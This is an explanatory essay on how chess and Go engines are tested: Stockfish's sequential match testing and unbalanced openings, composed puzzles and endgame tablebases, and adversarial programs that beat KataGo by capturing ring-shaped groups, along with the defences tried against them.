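This is a *sequential probability ratio test*. Its limits depend on the error rates that the developers accept. With 5% for each kind of error, the match stops when one hypothesis makes the results 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable as the other does (ln 19 ≈ 2.94). A clearly bad change fails quickly, and only close cases need very long matches. Fishtest uses a generalised version of the test that estimates unknown quantities, such as the draw rate, from the results.

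A change to Stockfish normally has to pass a match of fast games and then one of slower games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250830-1312* (2025) records the results for a change that simplified how Stockfish detects stalemate. Since the aim was simpler code, the change only had to avoid weakening the engine. The two hypotheses were therefore a loss of 1.75 points and a gain of 0.25. In the fast match of 191,520 games, the new version won 49,633 and lost 49,582, and the log-likelihood ratio reached 2.98. The slower match took another 212,934 games.

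Counting pairs instead of single games greatly reduces the number of games needed. When an opening favours White, each version may win once with White, and the pair ends 1–1. Counted separately, the win and the loss would add noise, but the pair is a tie. In the fast match, the variance of the pair scores was only about 46% of what it would have been if the two games in a pair were independent. A test based on pairs can therefore reach the same certainty with fewer than half as many games, or about 29,000 instead of 60,000 for a 2-point lead.

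### What happens when nearly every game is a draw?

By 2021, about 90% of Fishtest's games were draws because the openings were balanced and both versions of the engine were good enough to hold almost any level position. In August of that year, Fishtest switched to Unbalanced Human Openings, a set of openings that give White a clear advantage, compiled by Stefan Pohl, who runs a website on computer chess. Draws were expected to fall to about 50%, according to Pohl (2021), in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*.

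*Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* describes how Pohl made a later edition. He took games between players rated at least 2200 from a large database, cut them off after six or eight moves, and removed duplicates and positions missing either queen. An engine then evaluated the rest, which took about 80 days. The mildest set keeps positions where White is ahead by 0.85 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is roughly a pawn. These make up about 4% of the positions he started with. The openings are mined hard cases, since the moves come from real games but Pohl selected the few positions in which Black is in trouble.

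To compare opening sets, he had Stockfish 16 play another top engine, Torch 1, for 1,000 games with each. He tested two versions of each type of opening here:

| White's advantage | Games drawn | Stockfish's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None (balanced) | 91% and 92% | 24 and 15 |
| 0.85 to 0.94 | 57% and 54% | 85 and 82 |
| 0.95 to 1.04 | 46% and 43% | 77 and 92 |
| 1.05 to 1.14 | 36% and 33% | 73 and 67 |

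The differences between the unbalanced sets could easily be chance, but they all clearly differ from the balanced ones. Decisive games make the results noisier, so having fewer draws helps a tester only if the stronger engine's lead grows faster than the noise, as Stockfish's did. Judging by the figures for the mildest six-move set, a tester would need about a sixth to a third as many games as with balanced openings to be equally sure which engine is better.

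A simple model explains why the advantage should be neither too small nor too large. Assume that Black never wins. If engine A wins with White with probability a, and engine B does so with probability b, then A's expected score from a pair is

1 + (a − b)/2

In a balanced opening, each engine's probability of winning with White is close to 0, so the difference between the two probabilities is too. If the opening is hopeless for Black, both probabilities are close to 1, and nearly every pair of games ends 1–1. The better engine can win a position with White and then draw it with Black only if the opening is between these extremes. Pohl therefore recommends choosing a set of openings that gives between 45% and 60% draws.

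### Are lopsided openings a fair test?

PavelChess objected that many of Fishtest's openings were too lopsided to be useful. In a match between two copies of Stockfish from 500 openings, one copy could examine twice as many positions per move as the other. It won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122, so in about a quarter of the openings it lost a game despite this large advantage. A change worth one or two points would be even less likely to affect the results in those openings. One reply was that the developers were already tracking how sharp the openings were and saw no urgent need for a new set. Another was an invitation to make a better set and test it.

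The objection is right that hopeless openings waste computer time, but they shouldn't favour either version, because both get to play White. The developers ran a separate 10,000-game match for the stalemate change, and it shows an extreme case of this waste. Only 8% of the games were draws, yet 94% of the pairs ended level, and those pairs gave almost no information about which version was better.

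Another objection is that the openings change the ratings. Stockfish's lead over Torch was about 20 points or about 80, depending on the kind of opening. Larry Kaufman, by then a developer of Komodo, argued in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021) that if some testers use unbalanced openings and others don't, an engine's rating will depend on how many of its games come from each group. Corbit argued in Matovic's thread *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?* (2024) that a much weaker engine's rating will be too high because it can win from nearly won openings when it could never win from level ones. He didn't think this would change the order of the top engines.

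Developers mainly need to know which engine is stronger. In Kappe's thread *The trouble with UHO* (2022), Kaufman wrote that unbalanced openings greatly exaggerate the differences between engines, but that in his tests the same engine usually won with both balanced and unbalanced openings. He thought that changes to an engine's search would probably help regardless of the openings, whereas a new neural network might play better in the kind of position it was trained on. The Stockfish maintainer Joost VandeVondele also reported that one change gave quite different results with the two kinds of opening, though he considered the overall experience good.

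Fishtest has accepted or rejected changes based on these games for years, so Stockfish may have improved more in sharp positions than in quiet ones. When the switch was discussed, one participant said it would slightly favour changes that do well in sharp positions. Stockfish is unlikely to have overfitted to particular openings, because there are so many of them.

In the 2024 thread, Peter Berger questioned whether such games are worth winning, arguing that players care about level openings and mostly use engines to judge ordinary positions. He suggested having the top engines play weaker opponents from normal openings instead, to see which scores best. This would be closer to the natural distribution for a human player, but it would measure how well an engine beats weaker opponents, and the best engine for that may not be the best against its equals. Berger also admitted that finding suitable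 opponents would take a lot of time.

Rating lists that use more balanced openings have trouble separating the strongest engines. In figures posted in *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025), the top two engines on the volunteer-run CCRL list were 14 points apart, with margins of error of 17 and 14. About three quarters of their games were draws, even though their opponents were on average about 70 to 80 points weaker.

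Stockfish's developers still use the sequential test. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260101-1453* (2026) records a change that passed it in January 2026. In a match from *Dev Builds » 20251101-1036* (2025), 48% of games were draws, about the rate expected from openings that favor one side. The announcement of Stockfish 19 reports a gain of up to 44 Elo over the previous release, with more than three times as many game pairs won as lost.

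Pohl's own matches with much longer games showed a smaller gain of 30 points. His *VLTC Stockfish testing (vs. latest Stockfish release)* (2026) reports that by 5 December 2026, Stockfish 19 had played 39,000 of these games against 13 other versions and related engines, and Black had won 41 of them. Stockfish 16, from 2023, was 94 points behind Stockfish 19, so the test can still distinguish versions that are years apart. But the four versions from November 2026 were within 6 points of one another, with a margin of error of 9 points each. A match of 3,000 such games also takes five days.

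Draws are also becoming more common again. They made up 63% of the long games, above the range that Pohl recommends. He can switch to openings with a larger advantage for White, but fewer of these occur in human games. The eight-move set with advantages of 0.85 to 0.94 has 19,303 openings, while the one at 1.20 to 1.29 has 7,869. Larger advantages also bring more positions closer to a certain win. If two engines ever played perfectly, they would tie every pair of games, whichever side the opening favoured.

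## What do composed puzzles reveal about superhuman chess and Go programs?

Stockfish 15 scores over 99% on the Strategic Test Suite but fails on nearly half of the positions in two smaller sets designed to confuse engines. Zahavy and colleagues gave it 20 minutes per move on five sets of positions. They also tested the older Stockfish 8 and a retrained AlphaZero, which searched 100 million positions (*visits*) before each move.

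| Set | Positions | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite | 1,088 | 97.4% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Lichess | 560 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 93.7% |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 73.9% | 87.6% | 66.0% |
| Penrose | 53 | 32.2% | 56.6% | 45.3% |
| Challenge | 15 | 46.7% | 51.3% | 30.0% |

The top two rows make Stockfish look better than it is, because people had used Stockfish itself to check the answers in those sets. For the Lichess positions, Zahavy and colleagues took the 20,000 hardest puzzles from a larger collection and picked out ones that Stockfish 15 failed with a very short search. It solved nearly all of these when given 20 minutes, so they were difficult only when the search was short.

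The Penrose set tests whether a program judges a position correctly. An engine can play the drawing moves in the original Penrose position while rating it as lost, so the program has to estimate the result on a scale from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The estimate counts as correct if it is within 0.25 of the true value. Two positions by Penrose and their variations make up 29 of the 53 positions. Most of the others are *fortresses*, defensive formations that the other side can't break however many extra pieces it has.

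Some of the variations suggest what goes wrong. When Black had only one bishop in the original position, a web version of Stockfish correctly called it a draw. With two bishops, it got the answer wrong. It was right again when the second bishop was replaced with three pawns, which are worth about as much as a bishop, but wrong when one more pawn was added. The extra material is useless to Black in all of these positions. The program's answers seem to depend on how much material Black has rather than whether Black can use it, though the web version is weaker than the full program.

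One weakness of the set is that 46 of its 53 positions are draws, so a program that called everything a draw would score 87%, far more than Stockfish 15. Only the other seven test whether a program can tell a real fortress from a false one. In one of them, removing a black bishop lets Black's king escape, which turns a draw into a win for Black.

### Can AlphaZero learn the puzzles by playing from them?

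To find out why AlphaZero failed, Zahavy and colleagues trained several versions in a reduced configuration and gave them 1 million visits per position. The version trained by ordinary self-play solved 11.76% of the Challenge set and 3.64% of the Penrose set. For another version, they started half of the self-play games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. It solved 76.47% of the Challenge set and 96.23% of the Penrose set.

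The starting scores may be very low partly because of the reduced configuration. With the same number of visits, an AlphaZero trained in the full configuration solved about 29% of the Challenge set and 41% of the Penrose set. Each Challenge puzzle is worth six or seven percentage points, so small differences on that set mean little. The version that practised the puzzles still did far better than the fully trained one.

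Penrose has argued that human creativity is not entirely algorithmic. These results show that an ordinary learning program can solve his positions once it has practised them. Part of the difficulty was finding the right moves in the first place. The Challenge score rose to 88% when some games began partway through a solution, and to 94% when the program also chose its early moves more randomly. The last failures on the Penrose set disappeared when some games began with the count towards the fifty-move rule already up to 80% complete, which brought the draw much closer and made it easier to learn about.

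A program trained on a set of chess positions may learn to solve only those positions. Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero for this in two experiments, each using 36 positions from the Penrose set for training and the other 17 for testing. When they chose the 17 at random, most closely resembled training positions, and AlphaZero solved 15 (88.24%). When the 17 were the original Penrose position and all its variations, it solved two (11.76%), even though the training positions still included Penrose's other position, which uses a similar idea.

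Calling every position a draw would score about as well, so the 88% would not be impressive alone. But giving the same answer in the other experiment, where 15 of the 17 positions are draws, would also have scored 88%. AlphaZero seems to have learned to judge particular arrangements of pieces without learning a general rule about blocked positions.

The improvement carried over to close variations, so checking for overfitting with new variations of an old puzzle would have found no problem. Holding back a whole family of related positions is a stricter test. Still, 36 positions contain only a few different ideas, and training on many more kinds of fortress might carry over better.

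### How can theory supply both the puzzle and the answer?

In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Near the end of a game, walls of safe stones can divide the board into regions that no longer affect one another. In *combinatorial game theory*, the mathematics of games that split into independent parts, each region has a value, and a move's *incentive* is how much it improves that value. A move is optimal if its incentive is better than all the others. If several leading incentives can't be ranked against one another, a search has to compare only those moves.

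Searching the whole board is much harder, because the search must consider the order of moves across regions. Even if ten regions each had just one move left, there would be 3,628,800 possible orders. Someone who knows the theory can combine regions whose moves have very similar values, so that only one or two moves win, and by the smallest possible margin. They can also use the theory to identify those moves, even if no player could find them by looking ahead.

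*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on 22 such endgames from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. KataGo learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does. In each endgame, White moves first and can win by half a point. The study checked KataGo's play against an exact solver that applies the theory. The solver needs clear borders between regions, so the tests included modified versions of the problems with the same values but safer walls.

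| Positions | Number | Strong network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect play-outs | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of problem C.11 | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The solver generated the play-outs by playing perfectly for both sides from nine of the modified problems until the end. Many of the resulting positions have between 4 and 10 winning moves, while the composed problems have only one or two. The positions also get simpler as the players settle more regions. But they are not a natural sample of Go endgames, because they all come from composed problems. The gap between 73.6% and 98.3% shows that KataGo does worse at the beginnings of these puzzles than in their continuations, but not how often it makes mistakes in the endgames of ordinary games.

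More search did not reliably help. When Husna and Müller doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In the modified version of C.11, KataGo chose a winning move after a fairly small search and a losing move after a larger one. In problem C.3, it never found the only winning move, even with 200,000 visits. The same group's talk slides, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024), give KataGo's estimate of White's winning chances as 30–34%, when the correct figure is 100%.

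KataGo's search usually stops long before the end of the game and averages the network's estimates for the positions it has reached. If the network gives winning and losing positions similar estimates, averaging more of them may not show which move is better. Small fluctuations can then decide which move ranks highest, and Husna and Müller suspect that some of KataGo's correct answers were luck.

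Training may also have put little pressure on KataGo to learn these distinctions. In play-out positions where one incentive was better than all others, KataGo with 100 visits chose a winning move 97.6% of the time, but a move with the best incentive only 85% of the time. It often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. This doesn't change the result if the lead is large enough, but in these puzzles it can lose the game. Starting from 120 play-out positions that White should win, KataGo won 109 games against the exact solver and lost 11.

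Solvers are starting to give exact answers to other Go problems too. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses full-size problems about whether a group of stones can survive. Better solvers have raised the number solved in one collection from 11 to 83.

### What does checking every endgame position show?

*Endgame tablebases* list the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. An evaluator can therefore test a program on every position of a given kind, without sampling or guessing where the program is weak.

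In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design, on all the three- and four-piece endgames they considered non-trivial. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With a 400-visit search, Leela's strong network made no mistakes with three pieces. With four, it made 714 in 20.6 million positions, about one in 29,000. Without any search, it made 47,581.

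The network's mistakes were concentrated in unusual positions. When Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of moves to mate, the network alone tended to do worst in the smallest groups. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws, and the network made mistakes in 2% of these, compared with about 0.15% of the wins. This fits the idea that it had seen too few similar positions in training, but the researchers didn't count how often such positions occurred in its training games.

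*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared two engines on 17 types of endgame, using 1% of the positions for the five-piece types. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Some of the mistakes look absurd to a human player. With a queen and rook against a pawn, 87% of Stockfish's errors came in positions where the pawn was under attack.

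But those errors affected only 0.26% of the winning positions in that endgame, and nobody uses Stockfish without search. Sadmine and colleagues also set both engines to a rating of 2850, hundreds of points below Stockfish's full strength. In the four cases they repeated with a search of up to 400 positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes.

In the examples that Haque and colleagues studied, enough search corrected Leela's mistakes, although one took about 12,000 visits. In *Chess AI* (2021), though, Stockfish outperformed Leela on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composed endgame. Leela mostly searches moves that its network rates highly, so it can overlook a winning move that the network rates poorly. Stockfish's search is better suited to finding forced mates, but that doesn't help in positions where neither side can make progress.

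### What do these failures cost in real games?

Tablebase tests give every position equal weight, but a game may never reach most of them. Matches between an engine with tablebases and the same engine without them measure more directly how much endgame errors affect results. According to *Useful data*, a page of test results for Stockfish, six-piece tablebases added 15.8 Elo to Stockfish 8 but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15.

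The gain has since become almost too small to measure. In *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, Uski quotes a gain of 1.26 points for Stockfish 17.1 over 50,000 games, with a margin of error of 1.46. In *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, Uski gives a gain of 1.77 points for seven-piece tablebases, with a margin of 1.53. Mistakes in these endgames therefore have very little effect on the results of current versions of Stockfish, at least against an equally strong opponent.

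No tablebase covers fortresses with many pieces, so the evidence about them comes from individual games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a computer championship game in which Stockfish had a won position, but Leela built a fortress and drew. Although the win was gone, Stockfish still put its advantage at 7 after examining 11 billion positions, and this figure stayed above 3 for more than 100 moves. An advantage of 3 normally means a winning chance of over 99%.

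Leela has missed chances in games too. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, give a position from a game against Stockfish 12 in which White could force mate in five moves. Leela's network rated another move higher, and its search didn't find the mate after more than a million visits.

Human players have also exploited engines' trouble with blocked positions. Zahavy and colleagues recount that in 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until it overreached in playing for a win. Human wins of this kind have since become rarer.

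These games all attracted attention because something went wrong, so they don't show how often fortresses or missed mates affect results. Researchers could estimate that from a random sample of engine games, for example by counting draws in which one engine had shown a large advantage for fifty moves or more.

### Harmless curiosities or a missing concept?

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, often by steering the game towards positions it knows well. An *expert* finds the best move in any legal position. AlphaZero and similar programs are trained to be champions, so Zhou and Riis don't find it surprising that composed problems can defeat them. A program's failure on the Penrose position may be harmless to someone who only wants it to win engine matches.

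But people also use engines to analyse human games, which often contain positions that a champion would have avoided. Misplaced trust in an engine can then hurt a player's results. When Vladimir Kramnik prepared for a 2004 world championship game, his engine initially evaluated one line as winning for him. His opponent, Peter Leko, ran an engine for longer and found that his own attack would win. Zahavy and colleagues say that current engines solve that position easily, but similar cases still come up.

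Zhou and Riis also argue that some failures come from a missing concept. Their main example is Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There is a simple rule for who should win. Write the heap sizes in binary, one below another. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are lost for the player to move:

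| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 5 | 101 |
| 6 | 110 |

With one more counter in the last heap, the right-hand column has three ones, and the player to move can win. If any heap is hidden, the others give no clue about the result. In chess or Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead, so a neural network can learn useful approximations. In Nim, a network that hasn't learned the rule can do little better than guess. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, and it coped with fewer than ten heaps, although they thought such a program should manage more than fifty.

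The Go endgames resemble Nim in this respect. When the margin is half a point, a small error about one region can change the winner, so a generally good impression of the board is not enough. Ordinary games can also expose missing concepts. ELF OpenGo, another program in the AlphaZero style, often mishandled ladders, which are taught to beginners and involve one player chasing a group of stones diagonally across the board.

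Different training can give a program a concept it lacked. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten AlphaZero players and rewarded nine of them for reaching different positions from the others. They didn't train the team on any of the puzzles, but it solved 53% of the Challenge set, counting each puzzle that at least one player solved, compared with 30% for the ordinary AlphaZero. With the most suitable player for each opening, the team was also 50 Elo stronger than the ordinary AlphaZero in games. The same training improved both results, though this doesn't show that the puzzle failures had been making AlphaZero lose games.

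Monroe and Chalmers trained a larger network on games that an earlier version of Leela had played against itself. Without search, the network rated the fortress from the championship game as a probable draw and assigned a 93% probability to the only move that holds the fortress.

They also tested this network on a position where Black can trap a white rook by advancing a pawn. The network gave that move a probability of 37%. When they removed a white pawn that made the trap possible, the probability fell to 5%, even though Black now had more material. By contrast, the web version of Stockfish changed its answer on the Penrose variations when only useless material changed. One pair of positions is weak evidence, but it tests for a concept more directly than dozens of positions that are nearly all draws.

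## How was the cyclic-group weakness in Go programs found, and did patching it work?

The composed Go endgames came from people who had a theory about where a program might go wrong. In 2022, researchers found a much more damaging weakness in KataGo without such a theory, by training a second program to beat it. The second program learned to capture large rings of KataGo's stones.

In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate spaces, called *eyes*, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Unlike most groups, a *cyclic group* forms a closed ring, usually with some enemy stones inside. The opponent can surround the ring from the outside and fill its liberties, but the ring's owner can normally prevent this by capturing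 the stones inside first. Someone who has played for a few months might see the danger, but KataGo often rated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, writing as lightvector in an *Ars Technica* article about Go, offers a likely explanation for the weakness. To judge whether a group is safe, the network may have learned something like following it in every direction and adding up the liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A large ring has no ends, so the network may count the same liberties repeatedly, and a ring with five liberties might look as safe as a group with fifteen. The method works for more than 99.9% of the data in natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one.

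### How did a weak player learn to beat KataGo?

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the *adversary*, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. A program in ordinary self-play predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, but the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run this network on any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers. The adversary began with random play, so it first faced early versions of KataGo that didn't search ahead, then stronger ones as its win rate rose. This training was a form of adversarial search in which the inputs were whole games.

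The adversary first found a weakness in KataGo's passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules used here count every stone on the board, including stones that human players would agree to remove. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too early, and the adversary won on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

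Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule against early passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The rule had a cost, because KataGo now had to play in some positions where any move loses stones and passing is best. When they repeated the training against the protected KataGo, the new adversary discovered the rings. It also beat the original KataGo without the rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
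|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical fix. They also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, each taken from its last chance to win. It still chose a losing move in all five.

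Training this adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the paper's minimum estimate of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of games against the protected KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The adversary is a poor Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and was ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. A co-author who was new to Go beat it, so its wins against KataGo didn't come from being the stronger player overall. In the games the adversary won, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the cyclic group.

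### Did the method work for people and against other programs?

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a novice-level player should win almost no games. The adversary was also planning for KataGo's replies, which the other programs didn't always play.

People could adapt the method better than the adversary could. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage, and he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

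Some amateurs worked out the trick before Pelrine's wins became news. A player in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* reported beating a KataGo bot this way, though the bot used only 50 playouts (roughly, visits) per move. According to RobertJasiek and gennan in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a player ranked 5 kyu, well below expert level, also reported succeeding. These are single reports, so they don't show how often an average player would succeed.

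### Was the weakness already known?

Wu, posting as lightvector, wrote that he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and that both had "tons of trouble" with cyclic groups. Programs of this type were also known to misjudge the two-headed dragon, a ring of stones whose two eyes look false but keep it alive. Wang and colleagues say they learned about the problem only after training the adversary.

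Wu regarded Go programs' misjudgement of rings as a known oddity, like their trouble with ladders. Nobody seems to have known that an opponent could bring about such positions in almost every game. An expert-built set of ring positions could have measured the misjudgement years earlier, but it would have taken a separate test to show that a weak player could steer games towards it.

A natural sample of games would probably have made the problem look unimportant. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer wrote that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. Self-play games may also hide the error, because if both sides evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it.

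In Go, the opponent influences which positions occur. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), vulnerable rings are rare in human games, but a straightforward strategy can create them reliably. KataGo can therefore lose 97% of its games to an opponent that aims for this weakness, even if it almost never loses because of it against ordinary opponents.

Expert-built positions contributed to the discovery. Wang and colleagues say a board position by their co-author Michael Dennis inspired the project. They also show a hand-made position in which Black can win by joining separate columns of stones whenever White threatens to cut between them. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the time. But an opponent may never be able to reach such a position in a real game, whereas the adversary had to start from an empty board.

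After the adversary found the rings, designed positions helped confirm the cause. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that one had a complete ring and the other a broken one. The change barely affected the score and didn't change the best moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. A few parts of the network also responded differently to complete and broken rings, and KataGo's later training on ring positions changed those parts.

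### What happened when KataGo practised ring positions?

In December 2022, Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training. He spent several hours choosing examples from the adversary's games and making contrasting versions with different numbers of liberties or different eyes, so the set combined mined hard cases with expert-built ones. About 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions. Wu later added other rings that Go players had found online, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

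By May 2023, the original adversary rarely won. It won 5.9% of 2,000 games against a new version of KataGo playing without search, and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits. By the rule of three, its true win rate at 1,600 visits was probably below 0.75%.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the patched versions. It won 47% of 400 games even though KataGo now had 4,096 visits, and it won 7 of 40 when KataGo had 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but in the game they show, the ring was at the side of the board instead of in a corner. The clean result against the old adversary was correct, but it measured only how well KataGo defended against that opponent.

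The adversary had specialised too. After the extra training, it won only 56% of its games against the older, unpatched KataGo, down from 97%.

The patch did increase the compute needed to attack KataGo. The attacker's extra training took 1,155 processor-days, and its win rate rose much more slowly than it had against the unpatched program. Wang and colleagues guessed from the trend that reaching 90% would take about 10,000 processor-days. They thought that giving KataGo much more practice on cyclic-group positions might eventually make attacks require too much compute to be practical.

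### Did longer practice or a different network help?

Players in the OGS thread had wondered whether KataGo could learn to handle its weaknesses one by one until no obvious ones remained. The hope was reasonable because the known attacks fell into a few clear categories, such as early passing and rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this approach and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Pelrine and several other members of the original team took part.

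They attacked each defended program with an adversary trained or retrained to beat it. The last column compares the total computing power used to train the adversary, including training inherited from earlier versions, with the power used to train the program it attacked.

| Program | Attack | Program's visits | Won by the adversary | Relative computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
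| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

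The first defence was KataGo's main training run, which by December 2023 had included ring positions for a year. Wu added examples of the newest attacks in February 2024, but another adversary beat the May 2024 version by building larger rings. This adversary had a higher win rate than the earlier one, but because the two adversaries were different, the increase doesn't show that the extra examples made KataGo worse.

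In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then take one back. But that capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and the adversary uses the extra turn to rescue a group that should have died. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attack doesn't use rings, so no collection of ring positions, however large, would have tested for this mistake.

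More search helps considerably against the gift attack. *Positional adversarial training*, a page with games from these experiments, reports that Pelrine made the attack work against KataGo without search, but that several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. One newer ring attack was much harder for him to learn than another, even against the same version of KataGo. He needed more than 20 attempts to copy the harder one at 512 visits, but succeeded with the larger rings on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

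For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and retraining the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. KataGo, using 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against. But the adversary from the last round, which KataGo hadn't trained against, still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

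Since that adversary had developed alongside KataGo, Tseng and colleagues also trained a new one from an early version that had not yet learned to use rings. It still learned a ring attack, with 5% of the computing power, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds had protected KataGo against some attacks, but only when it searched enough.

They had also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The original 2022 version beat the patched one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 Elo. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength in advance because they cared more about resistance to attacks. A developer who wants the strongest possible program may be less willing to make this trade.

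The third defence tested an explanation for the weakness. KataGo used a *convolutional network*, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. Wu suspected that this design, together with the shortage of examples, led the network to count liberties by following a group around. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that the program, using 32,768 visits, played at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

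Without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the table overstates the compute needed for this attack, since most of it is training against KataGo. The retraining took about 410 processor-days, compared with 563 for the transformer program.

The type of network therefore doesn't fully explain the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct an error they all share. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, but didn't test this.

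### What did heavy training on a single problem achieve?

Around 2019, Wu had made much heavier use of designed positions to target problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this problem the hardest ever composed in Go. It includes a huge group that the opponent could capture immediately but must not capture too early. Such positions hardly ever appear in ordinary training games, and earlier programs almost completely failed to analyze this one correctly.

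In a post for the trading firm Jane Street, Wu describes training KataGo on the problem for a week with 28 graphics processors. About 70% of self-play games started from positions in the problem, compared with 0.08% for the first ring positions. One sixth of that 70% began at the start of the problem, and the rest began partway through known lines of play. The other 30% were ordinary games, to preserve KataGo's general strength. Wu didn't tell KataGo which moves people thought were best.

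KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, though it found one of the strangest only in the last few days. It also suggested three new moves in the main line. The best human analysis had Black winning by three points, but KataGo's estimates favoured White by one or two. Some of its estimates for side variations were still far off, and in some lines it needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what seemed the right move.

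Volunteers continued the work for months. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the interviewer mentions about eleven months of training in total by February 2022, leading to a 205-move line that White wins by one point. The line is very strong analysis but not a proof.

The training made KataGo useful for studying one problem, as Wu had hoped. But Wu reported no tests on other composed problems in his post, so it's unclear whether KataGo learned anything general about unusual fights. He wrote that KataGo seemed to have "dodged" its usual trouble with large fights and strange shapes for this problem, and asked whether there was a more general remedy. The ring attacks later exploited another combination of a large fight and a strange shape.

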